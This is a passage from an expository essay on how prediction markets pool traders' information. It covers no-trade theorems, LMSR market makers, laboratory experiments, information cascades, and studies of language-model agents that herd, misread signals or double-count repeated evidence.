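So far the traders have had someone to trade with, but on an ordinary exchange, rational traders may refuse to trade with one another even when they know different things. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, prove that private information alone gives such traders no reason to trade. They assume that the traders dislike risk and have already made every trade that suits their needs, so their only remaining motive is the hope of winning a bet. The traders must also agree on how to interpret evidence, and it must be common knowledge that both sides want the trade, meaning each side knows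 it, knows that the other knows it, and so on. Under these conditions, each trader treats the other's willingness to bet as evidence against taking the bet.

Their example has five possible states and an even-money bet between two people, here called Ann and Bob. The true state is 3. Ann knows only that it is 3 or 4, and Bob knows only that it is 2 or 3. On that information, each has a two-in-three chance of winning, so they would bet if neither thought about the other. But Bob would refuse if he knew that the state was 1, where Ann would probably win. So if Ann knew only that the state was 1 or 2, she would take Bob's acceptance to mean state 2, where she would probably lose, and she would refuse. By the same reasoning, Bob would refuse if he knew only that the state was 4 or 5. Both would therefore accept only in state 3, where each has exactly an even chance of winning, so even a slight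 dislike of risk is enough to stop them from betting.

Copies of one AI model probably come closer to these conditions than people do, since they interpret evidence in much the same way. People often trade because they disagree about what the evidence means. Milgrom and Stokey also show that a price can change to reflect everyone's information without any trade, so a lack of trade does not prove that the price is uninformative. But without trade, nobody profits from improving the price.

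A market maker that is willing to lose money solves this problem. Chen and colleagues explain that a market run on the LMSR attracts even rational traders with a common prior because its sponsor pays for their information. With $b = 100$ and a starting price of 0.50, the sponsor can lose at most $100 \ln 2$, or about 69.

The subsidy doesn't fully solve a second problem, which is that gathering information costs money. Traders in Ostrovsky's model receive their signals free, and *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* (2024) notes that his theorem doesn't cover traders who acquire information. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, consider traders who can either pay for research or learn from the price. If the price reveals everything, research earns nothing extra and nobody pays for it. But then the price contains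 no information, and research becomes worthwhile for someone. So no equilibrium exists unless something, such as random changes in supply, keeps the price from revealing everything. They conjecture this and confirm it in a detailed example. They also expect little trade when nearly everyone is informed or nearly everyone is uninformed, because the traders' beliefs are then almost identical.

This problem could be especially awkward for near-identical AI agents. Suppose ten copies of a model can each pay 5 to read the same article about the drug, in an LMSR market with $b = 100$ and a price of 0.50. The first to trade on the article expects to earn 8.2 (as in the earlier table), and the other nine earn nothing. If all ten buy the article and trade in random order, each expects to earn 0.82, which is a loss of about 4.2 after paying for the article. If none of them buys it, the price stays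 uninformed, even though a single buyer would have expected a net gain of 3.2. It would be best for exactly one copy to buy the article, but copies with the same instructions may all make the same choice. Giving them different instructions or having them choose at random would help.

### When traders reveal what they know

Even when a price eventually reflects all the traders' information, it may take a long time, depending on how their signals are related. Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, call signals substitutes if each is worth less to someone who already has the other, and complements if each is worth more. Under the LMSR, a signal's value is the profit an honest trader can expect from adding it to the price. The table gives this profit for two traders in four cases, with $b = 100$ and a correct starting price.

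| The two signals | First trader's expected profit | Second trader's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| The same article about the drug | 8.2 | 0 |
| Separate articles, independent given the outcome | 8.2 | 6.9 |
| Factory inspections, with independent halves | 21.6 | 34.7 |
| Two fair coins, security pays if they differ | 0 | 69.3 |

The articles are substitutes, so each trader wants to go first, while the factory inspections are complements, so each trader would rather wait for the other. Chen and Waggoner prove this quite generally. If signals are substitutes in a suitably strong sense, every trader reveals its information as early as possible in every equilibrium, and if they are complements in the same sense, every trader holds back for as long as possible.

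Chen and colleagues had already found this pattern in LMSR markets with two kinds of signal. When signals are independent given the outcome, immediate honest betting is the only equilibrium. In their example, buyers of a product bet on whether its maker used good or poor materials, and each knows whether their own item broke in the first month. The chance of a break is 1% with good materials and 10% with poor ones. Immediate honest betting is not an equilibrium when signals are independent outright, like the votes in an election if each voter knows only their own. Even if trading can continue forever, no equilibrium then reveals all the information in a finite number of trades, though Ostrovsky's theorem still allows the price to reflect all of it in the limit.

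Correlation between signals can therefore speed a market up. Chen and colleagues prove that informative signals that are independent given the outcome must be correlated overall, because they all depend on that outcome. This is why two separate articles about the drug agree 58% of the time. Traders whose signals are correlated in this way trade early and honestly, while traders who hold the independent votes have a reason to wait.

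Whether signals are substitutes also depends on the payment rule. Signals that are independent given the outcome are always substitutes under the logarithmic rule, but Chen and Waggoner show that they may not be under the quadratic rule, which scores forecasts by their squared error. In their example, an event has a 90% chance of happening and two traders each have a signal that is right 80% of the time. Neither signal alone changes such a strong expectation much, but two signals against the event can. Under the quadratic rule, a trader would therefore rather go second.

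These results suggest that when AI agents have similar knowledge, common facts will reach the price almost at once. Chen and colleagues describe trading on shared information as a race to use it first. If the agents are copies of one another, trades after the first add nothing to the price. Facts that matter only in combination are more likely to reach the price late, or not at all if the market closes early.

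### Nine traders against one

A market can correct a shared error over a series of questions by moving money from traders who were wrong to traders who were right. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, study how this works. A Kelly bettor stakes the fraction of its wealth that makes its wealth grow fastest in the long run. In their basic model, the traders ignore whatever the price might reveal about the others' information, so none of the reasoning in Ostrovsky's theorem takes place. If trader $i$ believes the probability is $p_i$ and holds a share $w_i$ of all the money, the price at which purchases and sales balance is

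$$p_m = \sum_i w_i p_i$$

which is an average of beliefs weighted by wealth. Afterwards, each trader's wealth is multiplied by $p_i/p_m$ if the event happened and by $(1-p_i)/(1-p_m)$ if it did not.

Suppose ten traders start with equal wealth. Nine are built on the same model and put the probability of an event at 0.8, while the tenth puts it at 0.2. At the resulting price of 0.74, each of the nine bets 23% of its money on Yes, and the dissenter bets 73% of its money on No. The event doesn't happen, so the nine lose their stakes to the dissenter. On each of the next two questions, the traders hold the same opinions and the outcome is again No, so the nine lose their stakes to the dissenter both times.

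| | Dissenter's share of the money | Market price | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First question | 10% | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| After one failure | 31% | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| After two failures | 64% | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| After three failures | 88% | 0.27 | 0.74 |

A majority vote would have been wrong every time, with nine votes for Yes and one for No. The plain average of the traders' opinions would never have changed. The market does better here, even though no trader has changed its mind, because the dissenter's opinion counts for more as the dissenter gains money.

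Beygelzimer and colleagues show that traders' shares of wealth change exactly as Bayes' rule would update the probability that each trader is the right one to believe, with the starting shares as the prior. They also show that there is a limit to how much worse the market can do than its best trader. If the penalty for each forecast is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, the market's total penalty exceeds any trader's by at most $\ln(1/w_i)$, where $w_i$ is that trader's starting share. For a dissenter who starts with a tenth of the money, this limit is about 2.3, however many questions follow. The plain average has no such limit, and after three failures its total penalty is 3.4 higher than the dissenter's.

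Adding copies of the mistaken model slows the correction only slightly. Each failure quadruples the dissenter's wealth relative to the others'. If all agents start with equal wealth, the dissenter holds most of the money after two failures against nine copies, and after five failures against 999.

The price can also become less accurate by chance. If the nine are right that each event has a 0.8 chance, two failures in a row will still happen one time in 25, and the price will fall to 0.42. Later questions would then tend to return the money to the nine. This kind of learning does not strictly require a market, because an operator who kept score and reweighted the forecasts by the same formula would get the same numbers.

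The correction requires a dissenter. If all ten traders assign the event a probability of 0.8, the price is 0.8, no wealth changes hands, and the price stays there no matter how often the event fails to happen. The dissenter needs money to bet with and must be right on later questions of the same kind. Those questions also have to resolve, because no wealth moves until they do.

The dissenter must also stick to its opinion. Beygelzimer and colleagues consider cautious traders who bet only part of the Kelly amount, which is equivalent to moving their belief towards the price. If the dissenter bets half the Kelly amount while the other nine bet all of it, the price on the first question is 0.77 instead of 0.74. Deferring to the price is sensible in a market of rational traders, but a dissenter who knows that the other nine are copies of one model has much less reason to defer, because it should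 treat them as something closer to a single opinion.

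## What laboratory markets with human traders have shown

Ostrovsky's theorem is about traders who can work out from each price what the others must have seen. Laboratory markets can test whether people do this. The experimenter decides what a security is worth, splits the relevant facts among the traders and pays them according to their profits. The experimenter can then compare the market price with the price that all the facts together would imply.

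### Insiders and scattered clues

In *Efficiency of Experimental Security Markets with Insider Information* (1982), the economists Charles Plott and Shyam Sunder began with markets in which some traders, the insiders, knew what the security would pay and the others did not. Once the traders had repeated the same market a few times, prices moved almost immediately to nearly the right level, and insiders earned hardly more than anyone else. The uninformed traders had evidently learned from the price.

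In that experiment, the market spread a fact that somebody already knew. Combining facts is harder. Plott and Sunder tested it in eleven markets, each with eight or twelve student traders (*Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information in Laboratory Security Markets*, 1983, published in a journal in 1988). In every round the state was x, y or z. If it was x, for example, the experimenters told half the traders that it was not y and the other half that it was not z. No trader knew the state, but the two clues together identified it, and every trader knew how the clues worked.

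*Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information* (Corgnet, Deck and colleagues, 2020) explains how a price could combine the clues. Suppose a security is worth 50, 240 or 490 with equal probability, and its true value is 50. Traders who know it isn't worth 240 value it at 270, the average of 50 and 490. Those who know it isn't worth 490 value it at 145. Anyone who knew it wasn't worth 50 would pay up to 365. So when nobody bids more than 270, a careful trader can infer that nobody has ruled out 50, which means 50 is the true value.

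Traders who acted only on their own clues would push the price to 365 whether the security was worth 240 or 490. Traders did better than that in one of Plott and Sunder's markets, which used the same three values with slightly different probabilities. In the last five rounds, the security was worth 240, 240, 50, 490 and 490, and the average prices were 240, 240, 50, 489 and 489.

Every trader in that market received the same payoff from the security. Six other markets also had only one security, but its payoff depended on who held it as well as on the state, and the traders mostly failed to pool their clues. In one of these, prices drifted upwards and then stayed at about the same level whatever the state was.

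A bid is hard to interpret when traders have different payoffs. In one arrangement, some traders received 70, 130 or 300 in states x, y and z, while others received 230, 90 or 60. Nobody knew anyone else's payoffs. A bid of 170 made sense for a trader of the first type who had ruled out y, and for a trader of the second type who had ruled out z. Someone who heard the bid could not tell which state the bidder had ruled out.

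Plott and Sunder got better results in two markets with a full set of contingent claims, where each state had its own security that paid only if that state occurred. Payoffs still differed between traders, but a trader who had ruled out state z had no reason to hold the z security at any price. A bid for it was therefore a fairly clear sign that the bidder thought z was possible. Plott and Sunder suspected that markets pool information when traders can connect other people's actions to a motive.

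### A failed replication

The successes came from only five markets. Corgnet and colleagues repeated each design four times, and the traders did not reliably pool their clues. Across the twenty sessions, a model in which traders ignore the information in prices predicted the actual prices better than the model in which they pool everything. The pooling model did better on a few other measures, such as how traders' profits compared in the markets with a single security.

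Corgnet and colleagues also calculated how these results should change a reader's confidence that such markets pool information. A reader who started at even odds should have been about 95% confident after the original experiments, and should be about 0.2% confident after the replication. The second figure assumes that any true effect is as large as the original results implied, so a much weaker effect remains possible.

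They then combined the two features that Plott and Sunder had tried separately. Each state had its own security, and each security paid every trader the same amount. In all eight sessions, the pooling model predicted prices better than either of the other two models.

| | Same payoffs for every trader | Different payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| One security | Pooling in 3 original markets, but not reliably in 12 repeat sessions | Little pooling in 6 original markets |
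| One security per state | Pooling in 8 new sessions | Pooling in 2 original markets, but not reliably in 8 repeat sessions |

Even in the successful design, the traders needed practice. One security in these sessions paid 525 in state z and nothing otherwise. In the first two rounds, its average price was 230 when the state was z and 224 when it was y, so an observer could learn almost nothing from the price. From the fifth round on, the price averaged between 428 and 531 when the state was z and never more than 129 when it was not.

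In *Information Aggregation in an Experimental Market* (1990), Robert Forsythe and Russell Lundholm varied whether traders had experience of the market and whether everyone knew everyone else's payoffs. The market pooled its traders' information when they had both experience and common knowledge of payoffs, but neither was enough alone. Knowing the others' payoffs rules out some explanations for a bid, but a trader still has to learn how to use that knowledge.

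These results are fairly encouraging for prediction markets, in which a Yes share pays everyone the same and Yes and No shares together cover every outcome. They are less encouraging for stock exchanges, where traders differ in their taxes, their tolerance for risk and their reasons for selling. Corgnet and colleagues warn that their positive result needs independent replication, since the original positive results had looked just as convincing.

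Theory had predicted that all of Plott and Sunder's designs would work equally well. The failures with a single security show that a market may not aggregate its traders' information even when the price could, in principle, reveal all of it. Traders' ability to interpret the price therefore matters as well as the security's formal properties.

### Public and private information in the price

Page and Siemroth (2021), in *How much information is incorporated in financial asset prices?*, estimate how much information prices reflect, whereas most of these experiments test whether a market pooled its information or not. They derived a method for estimating this separately for public and private information, and applied it to 664 experimental markets, which Galanis notes came from five studies. In such markets, the researchers know exactly which signals each trader received and which signals everyone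 saw. Prices reflected almost all of the public information but less than 50% of the private information.

The drug example from earlier can show what such shares might mean. Suppose four agents have all read one favourable article, and each has also found one favourable document that the others haven't seen. Each of the five items multiplies the odds of approval by 7/3, so the logarithm of the odds rises by the same amount for each one. A price that reflects half the private information would then include the article and the equivalent of two of the four documents. (This is only an illustration of a share, and not Page and Siemroth's own formula.)

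| What the forecast reflects | Probability of approval |
|---|---|
| The article alone | 0.70 |
| The average of the four agents' own forecasts | 0.84 |
| A price with all the public and half the private information | 0.93 |
| All five items | 0.99 |

The price does better here than the average of the agents' forecasts, even though it captures less than half of the private information. Each agent's forecast combines the article with one document, so averaging the four forecasts (on the log-odds scale) gives each document only a quarter of its proper weight. With $n$ agents, the average includes only $1/n$ of the private information. A market that captures half of it does better than the average if there are more than two agents, and the advantage grows with the number of agents, provided the market's share does not fall as more of them join.

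The result is less comforting when agents have a lot of knowledge in common and little of their own. Suppose the four agents have all read eight articles instead of one, and each still has one document of its own. The price would now reflect the equivalent of ten of the twelve items, which is only one more than any single agent already knows, and would miss the other two. An observer would probably still call the price well informed, because it reflects 83% of everything the agents know between them.

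AI agents built on similar training data may often be in this position. A market among them is worthwhile mainly for their private information, and human traders mostly failed to get private information into the price. Page and Siemroth's figures describe people in laboratory asset markets, however, and AI agents could get a larger or smaller share of their private information into the price.

Shared evidence can also lead traders to gather less information of their own. Ruiz-Buforn, Camacho-Cuena and colleagues (2020), in *Overweighting of public information in financial markets*, released a public signal in a laboratory market where traders could also acquire private information. Traders acquired less private information, and the price became less informative, mainly because the public signal influenced it too much. The researchers attribute this overweighting to strategic concerns about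 pricing. A trader who hopes to resell a security has reason to consider even a poor public signal, because other traders' bids will depend on it.

This failure differs from the double-counting in the earlier example, where the second agent did not know that the first had read the same article. Here, the traders know that the signal is public. Telling AI agents which documents the others have read would help with double-counting, but the agents might still give a shared document too much weight if they expect the others to do so.

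### Few traders and many outcomes

A market may also fail because it has too few traders. Healy, Linardi and colleagues studied this with groups of three in a 2010 paper, *Prediction Markets*. A simple task involved one event with two possible outcomes, and a complex task involved three correlated events with eight possible combinations of outcomes.

The experiment compared a double auction, in which traders post offers to buy and sell, with three alternatives. In the complex task, the auction did worse than an iterated poll, in which each person reported probabilities, saw the group's average and then reported again. When three people trade eight securities, they will often find nobody to take the other side of a trade, whereas a poll collects everyone's opinion on every outcome.

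Atanasov and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that markets can work with few forecasters. The results on the simple task support that claim better than those on the complex one. Their own evidence suggests that the trading mechanism is part of the problem. In a forecasting tournament, they randomly assigned more than 1,300 people to a double auction or a market using the LMSR, and compared the two on 147 questions. The LMSR was more accurate, particularly on questions with few traders and just after a question opened.

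The automated market maker gives a lone informed trader someone to trade with. One such trader can matter a great deal, because adding traders who know only what the price already reflects does not supply the missing information. Galanis describes a 2024 study by Peter Bossaerts and colleagues of real prediction markets that used the LMSR. Informed traders were a small minority of participants and the only ones who earned the profits that information should bring. Markets with informed traders forecast better than those without.

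### Reasoning about other traders

In the example with values of 50, 240 and 490, a trader has to ask what somebody with a different clue would have bid, which takes one step of reasoning about others. Harder markets require a trader to work out what the others have concluded from each other's behaviour. Galanis summarises experiments, mostly with games and puzzles, in which most people managed no more than two such steps. This limit is a plausible reason why some laboratory markets fail even when the traders' signals contain the answer, though few market experiments measure traders' reasoning separately.

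Traders who reason well can also fail to pool their information if they dislike imprecise beliefs. Galanis and colleagues predicted this effect and confirmed it in laboratory prediction markets. The market maker's opening price also affected how much information the traders pooled, although it contained no information.

In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) ran a field experiment on how long uninformative price movements can last. They randomly assigned each of 817 markets on Manifold to a purchase that raised the price by five percentage points, a purchase that lowered it by five, or no trade. The purchases reflected no information about the events, so well-informed traders should have reversed the price changes.

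The average gap between the raised and lowered markets started at about 10 points and narrowed to 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. In a smaller follow-up of 110 markets, which used a currency that traders could exchange for dollars, prices also moved only part of the way back during the first week.

Markets with more traders recovered faster. Those with at least the median number undid 33% of the shock in a week, while the others undid 17%. Recovery also seemed faster (47% against 23%) when the same question appeared on Metaculus, where traders could find a second opinion, but this difference may be due to chance.

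Part of a price shock can persist even if no trader mistakes the random purchases for informed ones. Rasooly and Rozzi simulated eleven traders with widely spread beliefs, limited money and an aversion to risk. These traders undid only about 40% of a shock, even though none of them changed their beliefs in response to the price. If traders adopt the price as their own belief, the shock never fades. The field data probably contain some of both effects, and the experiment does not separate them.

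In the same simulations, shocks had less lasting effect when the traders agreed with one another beforehand. By that logic, near-identical AI agents might protect a price rather well against random trades. But agents that push the price back towards their common belief after a random trade would also do so after an informed one, so their resistance is useful only if that belief is right.

### Signals that depend on one another

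Many of these experiments gave traders dependent signals, but usually as a fixed part of the design. In each round of Plott and Sunder's markets, half the traders held one clue and half held another, so each trader had the same evidence as three others in the eight-trader markets and five others in the twelve-trader markets. Some of these markets pooled the clues successfully despite this duplication, as theory predicts when traders know how the clues are distributed. But because every market had the duplication, it cannot explain why some succeeded and others failed.

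Healy and colleagues included correlated events, but their complex task also had eight outcomes instead of two. The double auction's poor performance could be due to the correlation, the number of securities, or the mental effort that both require.

Jian and Sami (2012), in *Aggregation and Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, come closest to isolating the effect. They ran laboratory markets with scoring rules like the LMSR and distributed information so that traders' signals were substitutes in some markets and complements in others. In markets where traders took turns in a fixed order, information reached the price more slowly when the signals were complements, and traders delayed more. This agrees with the theory that traders prefer to let others trade first when their signals are informative mainly in combination. The theory also predicts more bluffing in such markets, but Jian and Sami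 did not find it.

The fixed order itself made prices more accurate than free trading did. This may be useful to operators of markets among AI agents, who can easily make the agents take turns. Traders who know the order can also tell whose signal each price change might reflect.

Jian and Sami's comparison used informative signals that traders could interpret correctly, so it provides little evidence about shared error. The same is true of the other laboratory markets described here, whose designers generally wanted traders to understand their signals. A direct test could use the earlier example of the press releases. The experimenter would give every trader the same false account of how informative a signal is, vary how many traders receive such signals, and compare the final price with the average of forecasts the traders had made separately. If the theory is right, the market should do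 worse than the average, and the gap should widen as more traders join.

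## Herding among people and among AI agents

Herding can make traders lose information that each of them understands perfectly well, even when everyone reasons correctly.

### How a cascade starts

Suppose a coin toss picks one of two urns. Urn A holds two white balls and one black, and urn B holds two black and one white. People take turns drawing a ball from the chosen urn in private, putting it back and announcing which urn they think it is. Each earns money for a correct guess. The color of a drawn ball indicates the correct urn two times in three.

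The first person draws white and guesses A. The second also draws white and guesses A. The third draws black. If people who are torn go with their own ball, both earlier guesses reveal white balls, so the odds on A are 2 × 2 × ½, or 2 to 1. The third person should therefore guess A despite the black ball. (If the second person would have tossed a coin when torn, the odds are 5 to 4, which still favours A.)

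The third person would have guessed A after a white ball too, so the fourth person learns nothing from this guess. The fourth person and everyone after are then in the same position as the third, so they all guess A whatever they draw. Economists call this an information cascade. Abhijit Banerjee published a model of it in 1992, as did Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch.

If the first two guesses differ, they cancel out and the next two people start over. Two balls in a row point to the right urn with probability 4/9 and to the wrong one with probability 1/9, so one cascade in five is wrong. People late in a long queue are therefore right about 80% of the time, hardly better than a majority of five people who guess in private (79%). A majority of 101 people who guess in private would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

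A cascade starts because a guess of A or B doesn't show how sure the person is. If people announced probabilities instead, the third person would say 0.67 after drawing a black ball and 0.89 after a white one, so the fourth could tell which color the third had drawn. AI agents that post probabilities are therefore less prone to cascades than agents that only vote yes or no. An LMSR market offers similar protection because a trader can move the price to any level.

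Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, ran an experiment much like the urn game. Rational cascades formed in most periods when they were possible.

But people don't follow others as readily as the theory implies. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled 13 experiments of this kind. A player who wants to be right should abandon a private signal as soon as it is more likely wrong than right. The average player did so only when the odds against the signal exceeded 2 to 1. The third person in the urn game faces odds of exactly 2 to 1.

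Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, replied that the bias is real but smaller than Weizsäcker had found. Weizsäcker had estimated the reliability of the players' signals from the data, although the true reliability was known. Using the true values and 30,683 decisions, they found that players switched to following others at odds of about 1.6 to 1. Players followed others 60% of the time when that was the better choice, compared with 44% in Weizsäcker's analysis, and used their own signal 92% of the time when it was the better guide.

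This stubbornness costs the player a little money and helps everyone who guesses later. A third person who guesses B after a black ball is more likely to be wrong, but the fourth person then has three draws to learn from instead of two.

### Why a moving price stops most herds

In a market, unlike in the urn game, each purchase raises the price for the next buyer. Suppose an asset is worth 0 or 100 with equal probability, and each trader has a private signal that is right 70% of the time. A market maker sets the price at the asset's expected value given all the trades so far. After two purchases, the price is 84.5. A third trader with a bad signal values the asset at 70 and sells, while one with a good signal values it at 92.7 and buys. Each trade therefore reveals the trader's signal, so no cascade starts.

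Christopher Avery and Peter Zemsky showed in 1998 that herding can return if the market maker doesn't know whether anyone is informed. Hansen and Lee (2026), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, give a numerical example. There is a 15% chance that news has arrived. If none has, the asset is worth 50 and people trade at random. If some has, 95% of traders receive a signal. The market maker therefore treats each trade as only 14% likely to reflect a signal, and barely moves the price. But a trader with a signal knows that news has arrived, and so learns much more from earlier purchases than the market maker does.

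| After two purchases | Everyone is known to be informed | Market maker is unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 84.5 | 57.9 |
| Value to a trader with good news | 92.7 | 92.3 |
| Value to a trader with bad news | 70.0 | 68.6 |
| Best action after bad news | Sell | Buy |

A trader with bad news should now buy, because the two earlier buyers probably had good news and the price hardly reflects it. Such a herd is temporary, because the market maker keeps adjusting the price and eventually traders have a reason to act on their own signals again.

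Something similar might happen in an LMSR market that tightly limits the size of each trade, since the pricing formula does not depend on who is trading.

Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino tested both versions in 2009 on 32 people who worked for financial institutions in London. In each period, the traders decided what they would do after good news and after bad news, and a computer then picked one trader to trade. When everyone was informed, traders should always have followed their signals, but they fully did so in only 46% of decisions. In another 19%, they chose the same trade whatever their signal. Hansen and Lee estimate that these trades went against the market nearly twice as often as with it.

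When the market maker was unsure, herding would have been profitable in about 40% of decisions. Hansen and Lee estimate that the professionals took such an opportunity in only about 4% of decisions. Like the players in the urn experiments, the professionals seem to have relied too little on what others had done.

### Language models in the same market

Hansen and Lee repeated the experiment with four language models in place of the professionals: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro. Every agent saw the price, the past trades, and its own earlier decisions and reasoning.

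| Share of decisions | People | AI average | Claude 3.7 | Claude 3.5 | Llama 3 | Nova Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Everyone informed** | | | | | | |
| Followed own signal | 46% | 61% | 71% | 37% | 98% | 38% |
| Followed one signal, no trade on the other | 20% | 29% | 11% | 45% | 0% | 61% |
| Same trade whatever the signal | 19% | 9% | 18% | 18% | 2% | 0% |
| **Market maker unsure** | | | | | | |
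| Followed own signal | 51% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Same trade whatever the signal | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Herding would have been profitable | 40% | 37% | 31% | 47% | 22% | 47% |

The models never herded in either market. Hansen and Lee call it "rational" to buy on good news and sell on bad, and by that standard the models were more rational than the professionals. But some decisions that met this standard lost money.

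In most of their explanations, the models mistakenly valued the asset at 70 after good news and 30 after bad news, as if nobody had traded before them. In one round, the price was 62 after four purchases and a sale. Claude 3.7 planned to sell on bad news because 30 is less than 62. Given the earlier trades, the asset was worth 83 even to a trader with bad news, so the best choice was to buy.

The same mistake explains why the models seemed more rational when the market maker was unsure. The price then stayed near 50, so a model that compared it with 70 and 30 always bought on good news and sold on bad. When everyone was informed, the price moved further from 50. At a price of 15.52, one agent chose to buy even on bad news, because it still valued the asset at 30 when the right value was about 7. When Hansen and Lee fixed the price at 50, the models followed their signals more than 99% of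 the time.

Llama 3 was an exception. It mentioned the trading history more often and rarely relied on 70 and 30. Hansen and Lee caution that a model's stated reasons may not be its actual ones, though here the stated reasons fit its decisions.

Hansen and Lee then told the models when theory favoured herding. When the market maker was unsure, the models herded in 47% of decisions, although herding would have been profitable in 82%. Their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. Because the prompt identified the profitable moments, the result shows that the models could act on such advice, but not that they could work out for themselves when to herd.

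Agents that ignore one another's trades earn less, but they can make the price more accurate because each trade adds a signal. In Hansen and Lee's simulations of longer markets, prices converged on the true value faster when traders had the AI agents' habits than when they had the professionals' habits. When the market maker was unsure, the typical error shrank even faster with agents that had been advised to herd. But the average error never reached zero, because in a few markets the agents herded on a wrong early signal and the price stayed wrong.

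These four models are old, and their neglect of trading history may not be typical of newer ones. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) found a similar weakness in a different setting, where buyers could treat a long wait for a product as a sign that earlier customers thought well of it. No model reproduced all the human results, though this may be partly because the simulated earlier customers' behavior was uninformative. But *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) put fourteen frontier models in an auction market and found that they extrapolated heavily from recent price movements, expecting them to continue. So newer models do respond to past prices, though not necessarily by working out what earlier traders knew.

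### When red means good

In the original experiment, a white signal was good news and a blue one was bad. Changing the colours to green for good and red for bad made no real difference. When Hansen and Lee made red good and green bad, the share of decisions that followed the signal fell to 51%, and in 25% of decisions the models did the opposite of what it implied.

All of these reversed decisions came from Claude 3.5, which got every decision wrong. Llama 3 correctly treated red as good news but often treated green as good news too, and sometimes bought on either colour. Claude 3.7 and Nova Pro were largely unaffected.

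The models may have inherited this error from their training. When asked, they associated green with rising markets and red with falling ones, as Western financial writing usually does. Claude 3.5 evidently followed that association over its instructions. The experiment can't confirm the cause because it did not vary the training data. Models trained mainly on Chinese text would be a useful comparison, since red marks rising prices in China.

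If shared training text is the cause, it did not lead all four models to the same error. The Claude 3.5 agents, however, all sold when they had received good news, and they did not need to copy one another to make this mistake. A market maker who expected sensible traders would have taken each sale as bad news and moved the price the wrong way.

### When models follow the crowd

Models herd far more when they can see what is popular and lose nothing by following it. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, tested thirteen models on 48 newly written songs. Each agent saw the titles, chose four songs, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Only some groups of agents could see how many earlier agents had recommended each song.

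When the models saw the counts, their choices moved away from those they made independently. With the songs in random order, the average gap was about nine times as large as in a well-known experiment with human listeners, and with the most popular songs first, it was four times as large. For all thirteen models, when the popular songs came first, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than its independent appeal did. Human groups moved back towards their independent preferences in 15 of 16 cases, but the models' groups did not do so reliably. The comparison is loose, because people heard the songs and the models only read the lyrics.

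These results differ from Hansen and Lee's partly because the tasks are different. Recommending a song that already has 300 recommendations costs no more than recommending one that has none, so no rising price discourages latecomers. The song task also has no correct answer, and recommenders have no private signal of known accuracy to fall back on.

More capable models herded less. GPT-5 came close to the human level when popular songs were listed first. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper about models that assess applications in sequence, reports nearly the opposite. Small models agreed about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of errors, while large ones agreed more than 99.9% of the time and corrected almost none. The agents in that paper read each other's written reasons, which may be more persuasive than a count. But the figures don't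 establish that the large models were herding, because models that misread an application in the same way would also agree and leave the error uncorrected, even if none deferred to another.

### Counting one source several times

An agent can also give too much weight to what others report by treating repeated reports as separate evidence. In experiments, Enke and Zimmermann (2019), *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, found that many people do this, so their beliefs swing too far in response to stories that are told and retold. The bias varies a good deal between people and depends largely on how complex the problem is.

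Some recent language models avoid double counting almost entirely when they are told how strongly the reports depend on one another. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave models three reports from each of two sources. Every report was right 65% of the time, and the prompt stated how strongly reports from the same source depended on one another. Three agreeing reports should count as three if they are independent, as 1.70 if their correlation is 0.3, and as one if they are copies. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighted them almost exactly right. Claude Haiku 5.5 counted three copies as about 2.9 reports. GPT-6 Luna instead gave the reports too little weight, counting three as less than one at a correlation of 0.3.

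Opus and Sol ran with some reasoning, while Haiku and Luna ran without it, so the difference may reflect reasoning as much as the underlying model. Stating the correlation in the prompt also removes most of the difficulty agents would face in a real market.

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) tested older models on messier evidence in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*. They showed the models news reports about invented people and asked whether the reports' claims were true. The table gives the share of false claims each model accepted.

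| What the model saw | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three identical reprints | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three reprints and a note that they share one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
| Three differently worded reports | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |

The two small models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, treated the reprints as confirmation despite the note. Gemini 2.5 Pro arguably overcorrected. Its acceptance rate fell to zero, but it should have fallen only to about 64%, because three copies of a report provide no more evidence than one. The note may have made the claims look suspicious instead of prompting the model to count the source once.

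*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models discount exact repetitions, so they can detect some kinds of dependence. But exact copies are the easiest to detect, and rewording can disguise a copy. Even when Metales and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Pro that three differently worded reports were rewrites of one story, it accepted 36% of the false claims.

If the reports contain no clue to where they came from, better reasoning can't solve the problem. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) proves that no rule that uses only the reports can be right both when they are copies and when they are independent. In the earlier example of two articles about a drug, the right figure was either 0.70 or 0.84, so any single answer would be off by about 7 points or more in at least one case.

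### What hiding the answers can fix

In the urn game, collecting all the guesses before showing any of them would raise a large group's accuracy from about 80% to almost 100%, provided people read their balls correctly. The gain would not occur if they all read them backwards, as Claude 3.5 did with its coloured signals, and took a white ball as evidence for urn B.

| 101 people in the urn game | Each hears the earlier guesses | Majority of private guesses |
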